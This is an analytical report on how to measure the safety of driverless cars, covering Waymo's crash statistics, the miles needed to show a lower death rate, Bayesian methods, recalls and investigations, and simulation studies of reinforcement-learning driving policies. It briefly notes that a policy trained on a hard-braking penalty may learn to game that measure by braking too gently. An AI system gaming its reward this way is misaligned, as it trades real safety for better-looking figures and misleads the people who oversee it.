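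An older result suggests that those things may matter a lot. In 2017, Teoh and Kidd studied Google's self-driving cars, Waymo's predecessors, and found a crash rate 64% below that of human drivers, close to the 2026 figure of 68%. Engineers wrote most of a driving policy by hand then, so a large reduction apparently didn't require today's learned policies. The comparison is loose because the Google cars had safety drivers who could prevent crashes, while today's cars do a harder job without them. Still, the older result makes it risky to assume that learned policies are responsible for the current reduction.

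The types of crash don't settle the question either. Waymo's reduction is largest for collisions at intersections, which a policy trained to anticipate other road users might well avoid, but so might good sensors and a hand-written rule about not entering a junction until it is clear. The smaller reduction in rear-end crashes could mean that the cars brake in ways that surprise the drivers behind them, which would be a fault in the policy, or just that a car can do little about a distracted driver behind it. Jang looked for signs of the braking problem and found none, although the federal reports are a crude way to detect it.

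Waymo's headline crash rates also combine all software versions, covering every driverless mile since 2020, because splitting the data by version would leave too few crashes in each group. Most of the miles are recent, so the rates mainly reflect recent versions. But Waymo doesn't say which releases contained a policy trained by reinforcement learning, or how much of the driving that policy did, so outsiders can't compare crash rates before and after the policy was introduced.

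A safety case can still use the crash record to set an upper limit on the harm caused by the learned part. Cars that contained it had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so it can't have caused more than that, whatever its role in the driving. This limit depends on the rest of the car staying the same, and would no longer apply if a later version gave the policy more freedom or relaxed the check on its planned movements.

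No company has published crash rates for the same car with and without reinforcement learning. To compare them fairly, a company would assign the two versions at random to the same streets and hours. Waymo's fleet, at the 4 million miles a week reported in June 2026, would have around 140 injury crashes a year across both versions, enough to reveal a large difference but not a small one. Such a test would raise an ethical objection if the company already believed that one version was safer.

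## How many miles it takes to show a lower accident rate

A fleet can drive tens of millions of miles without a death and still not have shown that it is safer than human drivers, because deaths are rare with human drivers too. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or one every 92 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have a 58% chance of driving 50 million miles without a death.

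The usual tool for rare events is the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently and at a steady rate. At a rate of λ events per mile, a fleet that drives *n* miles should expect λ*n* events. The probability of seeing exactly *k* of them is

P(k) = e^(−λn) × (λn)^k / k!

Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death. Then *k* is 0, and the formula becomes e^(−λ*n*). If the death rate λ were 3/*n*, the probability of such a record would be e^(−3), or about 5%, and at any higher rate it would be lower. The 95% upper limit on the rate after *n* miles with no events is therefore about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

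Getting that limit down to the human death rate takes 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or about 275 million. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, made this figure famous and estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, called one of RAND's longer time estimates "just silly" because it assumed only 100 cars. Waymo, at 4 million miles a week, covers 275 million miles in about 16 months.

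### Showing an improvement of a given size

The 275 million miles are enough to show a lower death rate only if nobody dies during them. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, and a fleet with 80% fewer deaths per mile would still have a 45% chance of at least one.

Measuring an improvement is harder, because the fleet has to have enough deaths for the shortfall to stand out from chance. Over a billion miles, human drivers would cause about 11 deaths, and a fleet that was 20% safer would cause about 9. But a count that averages 9 often comes out at 6 or 12. For an improvement *A* over a human rate *H*, Kalra and Paddock's formula comes to

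n = (1 − A) / (A²H) × (1.645 + 0.842)²

The value 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.842 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Showing a 20% improvement (*A* = 20%) takes 11 billion miles. Because *A* is squared, a smaller improvement takes far more driving, and 5% takes 215 billion miles. Showing a 20% improvement in the injury rate takes only 161 million miles because injuries are more frequent, with 77 reported per 100 million miles.

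This formula replaces the Poisson distribution with a bell curve. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) rightly criticises this as inaccurate for low crash numbers, and the inaccuracy matters most for very safe cars. For an 80% improvement, the formula gives 177 million miles, which is fewer than the 275 million needed even with no deaths. The Poisson distribution gives about 580 million, which allows for two deaths.

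| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |
| 4 | 840 million |

The human fatality rate also changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. Live in the Future cites an NHTSA count of 40,990 deaths for 2023, which works out to nearly 1.3 per 100 million miles if people drove roughly 3.2 trillion miles that year. With that rate as the benchmark, the required distance would fall from 275 million miles to about 235 million.

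### Waymo's serious-injury crashes

Waymo had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, against 58 expected, and the difference is statistically significant under an exact test. Given a count of 3, the 95% interval for the true average runs from 0.62 to 8.77. If the true average were 0.62, there would be a 2.5% chance of 3 or more crashes, and if it were 8.77, there would be the same chance of 3 or fewer. Compared with the 58 expected, that interval is a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

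Nearly all the uncertainty in comparing Waymo with human drivers comes from the group with fewer miles, so it hardly matters that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the trillions of miles that Americans drive. For example, Waymo had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Once the human group has more than 100 million miles, adding to it makes almost no difference to the uncertainty interval.

The weak points are the crash count and the human benchmark. A federal report copied in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes a speeding SUV that hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale in June 2026, seriously injuring the SUV's driver. Waymo's Phoenix-area figures imply only one serious crash there to date, which is probably a fatal one in Tempe, so the Scottsdale crash may be missing from the count because it is still awaiting a police report. Even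 if the true count were 6 and the benchmark were twice what it should be, the interval would still put Waymo at least 55% below human drivers, so the miles are sufficient to show a lower rate of serious-injury crashes.

### Waymo's deaths

Driverless Waymos had been involved in three fatal crashes by 28 August 2026 and were at fault in none of them, according to Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*. The earliest was a multi-car collision in San Francisco in January 2025, which Waymo blamed on human drivers, NBC Bay Area reported. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing for a turn. According to Waymo's account in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, the rider fell into the road beside the car. Another vehicle then hit the rider.

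The third death happened in Dallas in August 2026. An SUV struck a man who had walked into the road, and he fell into the path of a Waymo. Waymo told CBS News that its car had slowed to about 5 mph and that the man struck its left rear (*Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*).

There may be a fourth. Soha's *SUV phóng nhanh qua ngã tư* reported that an SUV hit two stopped Waymos in Phoenix on 16 November and that the SUV's driver went to hospital in an extremely critical condition. Waymo said the SUV was travelling at more than 128 km/h.

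Only the first two deaths fall within Waymo's 271.3 million published miles. The Dallas death happened outside both the period and the five areas that those miles cover. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about 3 deaths over the same distance. The exact 95% interval for a count of 2 runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so Waymo's rate could be anywhere from about a twelfth of the national rate to nearly two and a half times that rate.

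The benchmark is also a poor match. The national rate includes rural roads and freeways, where crashes are faster and deadlier, so it is probably too high for city streets. But it counts each death only once, which makes it too low to compare with a tally of every death involving a Waymo, including those in which the Waymo was merely present. If two human drivers collide and one dies, the national rate counts one death, even though both drivers were in a fatal crash.

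Counting only deaths that were the Waymo's fault would give zero, and the rule of three then puts the upper limit at 1.1 per 100 million miles. This happens to be almost exactly the national rate, but that rate is too high for a fair comparison. It includes deaths that weren't the driver's fault and covers more than city streets, and correcting for either would lower it.

The record makes it unlikely that Waymo's cars are several times deadlier than human drivers, but it doesn't yet show that they are less deadly. With three deaths, Waymo would need 711 million miles to show a death rate below the 2013 rate for human drivers. Its total was 170.7 million at the end of 2025, according to an earlier version of its safety page, and rose by about 100 million in the next six months. At that pace, the fleet would reach 711 million miles in the second half of 2028, and that would be enough if nobody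 else dies in a crash with one of its cars.

### What a new release does to old miles

These calculations treat the fleet as a single driver who never changes. In the mailing-list exchange about RAND's figures, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher at City, University of London, who defends the report's conclusion but notes that it assumes neither the car nor the way people use it changes. A company that retrains its driving policy changes the car with every release, and no number of miles driven by the old policy can show where the new one is worse.

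A release in use for three months at Waymo's pace covers about 52 million miles. If nobody dies, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5.8 deaths per 100 million miles, more than five times the national rate. Serious-injury crashes are more useful because human drivers would have about 11 of them over that distance. A release with none would have shown a reduction of at least 73% in such crashes without data from earlier releases.

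It is much harder to tell whether a release is worse than the one before. Suppose retraining raised the rate of injury crashes by a fifth, from 0.67 to 0.80 per million miles. Detecting that increase with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of success would take about 245 million miles, or 14 months of driving by the whole fleet. Waymo would probably have replaced the release long before then. Federal crash reports name the software. For example, one in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) carries the label "5th Generation ADS, Version 10". But Waymo publishes its mileage by city, not by version.

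The simplest ways to treat miles driven before retraining are to count all of them, which assumes that retraining changed nothing that matters, or to count none, which discards useful information. A third option relies on a simple safety layer that stays the same when the learned part of the car is retrained. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that if this layer prevents most accidents, the car's overall accident rate might stay roughly constant. They also note that a retrained policy makes different mistakes, which the layer may not catch as well as it caught the old ones.

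Another approach is to extrapolate the trend in disengagements, the moments when a safety driver takes over. California once gave researchers a long record of these, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's data in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). Such a model can help a company plan its testing. But the 2020 paper rightly argues against basing safety decisions on it, since takeovers can become rarer without the car improving, if drivers trust it more or the routes become easier.

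### Conservative Bayesian inference

Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Bev Littlewood and others have worked on a more careful method called conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, which describes how likely each possible accident rate is before any driving, and updates it with the evidence. Nobody has a well-founded prior for deaths per mile, so in the conservative version the assessor states only one or two limited beliefs. The method then considers every prior consistent with those beliefs and reports the result for the least favourable one.

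Suppose an assessor has confidence θ, before any road testing, that the car meets an ambitious target rate ε, and wants to show that its rate is below some higher figure *p*. The least favourable prior puts the remaining doubt just above *p*, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest kind to expose by driving it. The odds that the car is good start at θ/(1 − θ), and *n* miles without a death multiply them by e^((p − ε)n). Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the car must drive

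n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

Zhao and colleagues set *p* at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of it. An assessor who starts out 90% confident then needs 69 million miles without a death, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. At 50% the formula gives about 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure. At 95% it gives zero, because the assessor already has the confidence that the driving was meant to establish.

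The reduction in required miles therefore comes from the prior confidence, and it is hard to see what could justify 90% confidence in a hundredfold improvement for a learned policy. Zhao and colleagues say this confidence would rest mainly on simple safety components outside the machine learning, which engineers can verify by established methods. Waymo has the most miles, but its onboard checking layer also draws on reinforcement learning techniques, so the company may not be able to rely on this argument.

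A single death also eliminates the saving, raising the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion by the same method. A car that met the target rate would almost never kill anyone, so a death is strong evidence that the car has missed it. The 1.6 billion figure depends on the lowest death rate assumed possible for any car, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile to allow for events like a burst tyre. Raising this floor to 10⁻¹² lowers the requirement to about 920 million miles. Neither floor makes sense if the count includes deaths caused by other drivers, because no driving policy can reduce those to almost nothing.

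For a new version, the assessor adds a belief φ that it is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues work through the case of an old version with 69 million miles and no deaths:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did from scratch, because the assessor had direct 90% confidence that the old version met the target but has only the weaker claim that the new one is probably no worse. An assessor who could justify the same direct confidence in the new version should use that instead.

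The result depends heavily on φ, which is very hard to check with crash data. A company might argue that 99 of its last 100 releases were no worse than their predecessors, but establishing this for even one release could take the 14 months of driving calculated above. Such confidence can also be misplaced. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June 2026 over failures at freeway construction zones, but the incidents that led to California's freeway ban came after that fix, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The fix didn't remove the fault it was aimed at, though this doesn't show that the later software was worse overall.

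In one of those incidents, three Waymos entered the same closure. Both the Poisson distribution and these Bayesian methods assume that failures are independent, but cars running the same policy tend to fail in the same situations. When failures cluster, a given number of miles provides less evidence than the formulas assume.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) lists retraining among the changes that put old evidence in doubt, but models only a change of season for the same car. In its example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and additional winter driving has diminishing returns. The 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter draws on a drop in the share of hazardous scenarios from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. A retrained policy has no equivalent of these weather statistics, and the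 paper leaves software updates to future work.

The quality of the data also matters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers an onboard monitor that can fail by braking when there is no hazard or by missing a real one. If the log records that the monitor failed but not which way, even an assessor who tries to use the numbers cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

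Salako and Muhammad also describe a more practical scheme called confidence bootstrapping, in which a company releases a new version to a few cars and expands as safe miles accumulate. A twentieth of Waymo's fleet drives about 800,000 miles in four weeks and would normally have about one injury crash every two months. A release that was ten times worse would have about five in those four weeks. Staged release therefore limits the damage from a very bad policy, but it would not catch one that is only slightly worse than the current version.

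### Near misses, hard braking and other substitutes

Deaths are too rare to judge a release by, so engineers look for more common events that might stand in for them. The closest substitutes are less serious crashes, and Waymo's figures can be used to test how well one level of harm predicts the next. Injury crashes fell by 82%. If serious crashes had fallen by the same proportion, there would have been about 10, and the chance of seeing only 3, as Waymo did, would have been under 1%. The drop in injury crashes therefore understated the drop in serious ones, perhaps because so many of the remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions at modest speed.

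For deaths, the error may go the other way. About 3 deaths would be expected at the national rate. If deaths fell by 95%, as serious crashes did, there would be about 0.15, and the chance of two or more would be about 1%. There were two. That is very little evidence, and the benchmark is crude, but a plausible explanation is that when a policy avoids most of the serious crashes it would cause, those that remain are mostly caused by other people, some of them at extreme speed. These data don't support applying the 95% figure to deaths.

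Waymo also estimates the change in speed in each collision, known as delta-V, which it calls one of the most important predictors of injury in crashes between vehicles. Because the link is physical, it should hold whoever is driving. But there is no delta-V without a crash, and Waymo can't estimate a reliable human benchmark for the mildest crashes.

Near misses are far more common than accidents. A typical definition uses time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 15 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 1.5 seconds. Hard braking is even easier to record, and some insurers already use it to set premiums because customers who often brake hard tend to make more claims.

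Human drivers often brake hard because they noticed something late, whereas a driverless car may brake hard because it detected a child early and brakes without hesitation. In reinforcement learning, a measure also stops being independent evidence about the policy once it is part of the reward. If the reward function penalises hard braking, for comfort or to improve the safety statistics, training will reduce hard braking whether or not this reduces danger, and the policy may learn to brake too gently when the car needs to stop.

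Some dangerous behaviour involves no hard braking. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it wasn't qualified to use, and it stopped in the right lane. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, four vehicles got past, but after more than two minutes an SUV swerved around the Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The truck's two occupants complained of back pain, though they could easily have died. A count of the Waymo's hard stops would have missed the two minutes of danger before the crash.

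Engineers can also simulate what would have happened if a safety driver hadn't taken over, and count the simulated collisions. Salako and Muhammad point out that the results depend on a model, including its assumptions about how other road users would have responded. To validate any of these substitutes for a particular policy, a company has to compare it with that policy's actual injuries. Waymo has had about 180 injury crashes across all its releases, which is enough for a first test of whether near misses predict injuries. But a policy released last week has almost none.

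## Investigations of failures on the road

In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis in Austin, Texas, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The cars hit nobody, so the incidents didn't raise Waymo's crash rate. Investigators can find a fault like this before it injures anyone, and can sometimes trace it to the car's perception, its decisions, the company or another road user, but they usually can't say how common it is.

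Two federal agencies conduct most of these investigations in the United States. NHTSA regulates vehicle safety and can press a company to recall its cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the causes of accidents and recommends changes, but can't enforce them. Driverless cars seldom have to go to a garage for a recall. Waymo owns its cars and usually sends them new software, sometimes weeks before it files the recall.

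### Uber and Cruise

Teoh and colleagues mention two crashes that were each enough to end a company's driverless programme. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The NTSB named the safety driver's looking at her phone as the probable cause and also blamed Uber's poor safety management.

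In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped, but its software then moved the car again in an attempt to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a crash. It had left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA, so the company's honesty became an issue as well as its software.

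### School buses in Austin

Waymo explained the school-bus fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, when Waymo changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do, in a software release dated 20 August 2025. With the new predictions, the system sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

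The car had recognised the bus and responded to it, so the fault was in its decision-making. A change to one component had made an older one dangerous. Waymo had installed the release widely by mid-September and dates the first known event to 22 September, so the early rollout apparently didn't reveal the problem. A few cars may not meet enough stopped school buses in a few weeks to expose such a fault.

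Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. A week later Topka (2025), NHTSA's head of defects investigation, asked Waymo by email whether it would file a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed one on 10 December and linked 12 traffic citations to the fault.

The school district had counted more violations than that. Its lawyers' letter of 20 November, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), reports 19 since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the Waymo was still in the road when it drove on. Five violations came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. Those five don't prove that the fix failed, because some cars may have been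 running the old software until 17 November. The district asked Waymo to stop driving at the beginning and end of the school day, and says Waymo refused.

The violations then became rarer but didn't stop. The district had recorded 23 by late January, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). At the earlier rate, allowing for about three weeks of school holidays, there would have been about nine more violations after the letter, but there were four. The fix probably helped, though the numbers are small.

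At least one of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how, on 12 January, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. Its software sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Changing the software's priorities could not have corrected the agent's mistake. But Waymo had designed the system so that one wrong answer from a remote agent could override a correct stop. School Bus Fleet reported that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how companies use remote staff.

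Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the company performed better than humans around school buses. He pointed to the 10,000 or more violations a year that human drivers had been committing in the district. He may be right, but as with crashes, comparing the two groups requires knowing how many stopped buses each one met. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for every car.

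In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a completed recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymos. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix may still have lowered the incident rate, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months when Waymo replaced it, while incidents could accumulate for much longer afterwards, in a larger fleet. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the agency's filing marks the incident total as confidential, so outsiders can't work out how the rate changed.

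Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That period includes the summer holidays, and police can only issue a citation if somebody records the violation. An autumn term without citations would still be decent evidence that the later changes worked better than the first fix.

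The recall may not have covered the whole problem. Blad reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025, a period that begins three months before the faulty release. Any that happened before late August must have had another cause.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs the crash from video. The girl got out of a car waiting in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it and behind a large SUV. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. It braked but hit her with its front right corner. The preliminary report gives no probable cause.

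Waymo says its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. Using its own model, Waymo estimates that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both figures are right, the Waymo hit her with less than a fifth of the energy. This is strong evidence of a fast reaction, although the model comes from Waymo, the company under investigation.

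NHTSA is investigating whether the car drove with appropriate caution, given that children were arriving at a school nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Waymo's comparison apparently starts from the car's speed of 17 mph, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly before any child appeared.

A slightly lower speed could have prevented the collision. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount with every metre. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 17² − 6² = 253, and 15² is only 225. So at 15 mph, braking equally hard from the same point, the car would have stopped before reaching her. The limit was 15 mph in the school zone that ended about 40 feet before the point of impact. This doesn't make 17 mph illegal or even unreasonable, but it shifts the argument from how quickly the car reacted to what speed it chose.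 In a policy trained by reinforcement learning, that choice would depend on the reward function, as in the parked van example.

### Freeway construction zones

In April 2026, six Waymos in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a lane and into active roadworks. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News that his car had sped up in a construction zone in May, with police in the distance. Waymo paused freeway rides in four metropolitan areas and decided on a recall in June.

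NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the problem to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards (a decision-making fault) "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone (a perception fault). Waymo doesn't say how many of the 13 entries involved each. Better cone detection won't help if a car detects the cones but gives priority to avoiding another hazard.

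Waymo updated its software in June to try to correct both faults. The update also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. By late July the company was gradually bringing passengers back to Phoenix freeways, according to KJZZ's *After a 2-month pause for updates, Waymos gradually return to Phoenix freeways* (2026). But Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymos entered closed freeway lanes in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and in three more on 9 November.

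California's freeway ban followed two days later. The state also cited a Waymo that had tried to pass police cars as they slowed traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo then suspended freeway service everywhere and filed another recall. The interim remedy is to keep the cars off freeways while engineers work on a permanent fix.

### One fault in thousands of cars

Five Waymos in Phoenix misread a closed ramp on a single day, whereas one human driver's mistake is little help in predicting what the next driver will do. After a Waymo passed a school bus in Atlanta, NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened, because the fleet was then driving about two million miles a week.

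Shared software also makes repairs much faster. Waymo updated every affected car for the school-bus fault in 12 days, and no authority could retrain all of Austin's human drivers in that time. But the August release spread the fault through the fleet by the same route, and a quick update only helps if engineers have understood the cause. Waymo's five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026 had mixed results:

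| Recall | Cars | Fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drives on before a school bus has finished loading or unloading | Software; NHTSA is reviewing whether it worked |
| April 2026 (filed in May) | 3,791 | Slows but may not stop for floodwater on faster roads | At filing, limits on where and when cars drive |
| June 2026 (filed in July) | 3,871 | Enters freeway construction zones | Software; closed-lane entries continued in the autumn |
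| November 2026 | 4,488 | Enters closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving; permanent fix pending |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Responds wrongly to hand signals from police and other emergency staff | Software, installed before the recall |

The flood case is the clearest failure of decision-making. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo on a 40 mph road detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and still drove into it. Waymo restricted its cars' operation the same day, but in May another empty car stopped in floodwater in Atlanta. Such restrictions shrink the operational design domain without changing the driving policy. They can protect the public immediately if the company can predict where the dangerous conditions will occur.

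According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, the hand-signal recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer directing traffic and then something blocked the officer from view. The car may have treated the instruction as over once it could no longer see the officer. If so, it interpreted the signal correctly but did not retain it, which is neither purely a perception fault nor purely a decision-making one.

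### Harm without a crash

The Arizona Daily Star found no Phoenix incidents related to freeway construction in the federal crash data, although Waymo's recall report lists six times its cars entered construction zones there. Both can be correct, since a car can drive through a construction zone without crashing. The crash rate therefore doesn't measure the danger these entries posed to workers.

Autonomous cars can also do harm when they are stationary. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reported that during a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymos that could not handle the dead traffic lights froze and blocked other vehicles. If a frozen car delays an ambulance, a patient could die, and no crash count would include that death. A company that judged its driving policy only by collisions could improve its figures by making the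 cars stop whenever the policy was uncertain.

Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB is also reviewing cases in Austin of Waymos driving past lowered railway-crossing arms and of a car going the wrong way on a university campus. A car can make either error many times without a crash if no train or oncoming vehicle is nearby.

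California now lets police cite the owner of a driverless car for its traffic violations, and requires companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* adds that those officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Citations could provide a useful public record of bad driving that causes no crash. An order to leave will work only if the cars can still move, and stalled cars were the problem in the power failure.

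### Whether a learned policy was responsible

The recall reports on school buses, floods and construction zones don't mention reinforcement learning or any other kind of training. The space for the cause of the defect on the federal form is blank in all three. The NTSB's two preliminary reports also don't say which parts of the car's software were learned.

The school-bus report comes closest, because it traces the fault to a new method of predicting other road users. That method may well be a neural network, but Waymo doesn't say whether it is, or how it trained the component that decided to drive on. In both the school-bus and construction-zone reports, Waymo describes cars "prioritizing" the wrong thing. A badly weighted reward function could cause this, but so could a hand-written rule with its conditions in the wrong order.

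There is even less evidence about Tesla's robotaxis. NHTSA opened an investigation into the company's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). An investigation is not a finding of fault, and one day of service provides very little driving to examine.

Regulators can demand much more information than they publish. In its information request on school buses, NHTSA told Waymo to explain the decision behind each violation, and to supply views of the system's perception and planning wherever video didn't make the behaviour clear. It also asked for every relevant design change since March 2020. But in none of its 12 requests did NHTSA ask specifically how Waymo trained a component or what reward function it used. NHTSA could test whether reinforcement learning caused a failure by asking the company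 to reconstruct the incident in closed-loop simulation and run it with the policies from before and after reinforcement learning. If only the later policy drove past the bus, reinforcement learning would be the likely cause.

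## Simulation experiments on training cars by reinforcement learning

Researchers have used simulation to compare driving policies trained by imitation with ones trained by reinforcement learning (RL), a comparison no company has published for the road. They put both policies in the same traffic and count the crashes. The RL-trained policy usually crashes less, and its advantage tends to be largest in dangerous situations. But RL on its own has sometimes done worse than imitation, and almost none of the evidence comes from real cars.

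### Why copying human drivers falls short

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis et al., 2026) gives an example of imitation failing once a car has strayed from its usual path. The car starts near the edge of the road and needs to make a slow, careful turn. The version trained on human recordings steers too little and drifts off the road. Recording more human driving helps only slowly, because good drivers rarely get into this position.

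Imitation training also does not weight errors by their consequences. It penalises steering 30 centimetres too far to the right about as much beside an empty pavement as beside a cyclist.

### Waymo's BC-SAC

In 2022, Waymo researchers tried to supply the missing information about consequences. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used over 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco to train a policy that maximises the sum of two terms:

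E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E[log π(a | s)]

The left term is the expected return, calculated from the policy's own driving in simulation. The right term is the usual imitation objective, weighted by λ. Both terms guide the policy in familiar situations, but only the reward guides it where there are no recordings to copy.

BC-SAC combines behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation, with soft actor-critic, an RL method. In soft actor-critic, one network (the critic) estimates the return from each possible action, and another (the actor) learns to choose actions with high estimated returns. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor trying alternatives.

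The reward covers only collisions and leaving the road. If *d* is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, the collision reward is

R = min(*d* − 1, 0)

At 40 centimetres the car loses 0.6 points per step, and beyond a metre it loses nothing. The off-road penalty likewise begins a metre inside the edge of the road and reaches its maximum of 2 points a metre outside it. Neither formula rewards progress, so a car parked in an empty space would get a perfect score on both, and the car keeps moving because of the imitation term.

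Lu and colleagues also trained a model to predict which recorded scenes would lead to a crash or near miss if an existing Waymo planner drove them. All the policies below were trained on the most difficult 10% of scenes. A failure is any collision or departure from the road within a 10-second scene.

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human |
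|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL (imitation with practice in simulation) | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

The reported 38% reduction in failures compares MGAIL's 4.21% failure rate on the hardest scenes with BC-SAC's 2.59%. MGAIL's rate varied by about one percentage point between training runs, so the size of the reduction is uncertain. Over all scenes, BC-SAC failed slightly more often than MGAIL and covered less distance. RL without any imitation performed worst of the four methods over all scenes, and it swerved and accelerated abruptly. Adding a small reward for progress made BC-SAC cover more distance without much loss of safety, but a large one made it less safe.

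The other road users in these tests replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react. If BC-SAC slowed down where the human hadn't, the car behind might run into it. Lu and colleagues sorted a sample of failures by cause, and this kind of collision made up 15 of BC-SAC's 40 failures but only 6 of MGAIL's 40. If that sample is representative, leaving these collisions out would widen BC-SAC's advantage on hard scenes from 38% to about 55%. But leaving them all out would be too generous to BC-SAC, since a car that slows unexpectedly on a real road may also get hit from behind.

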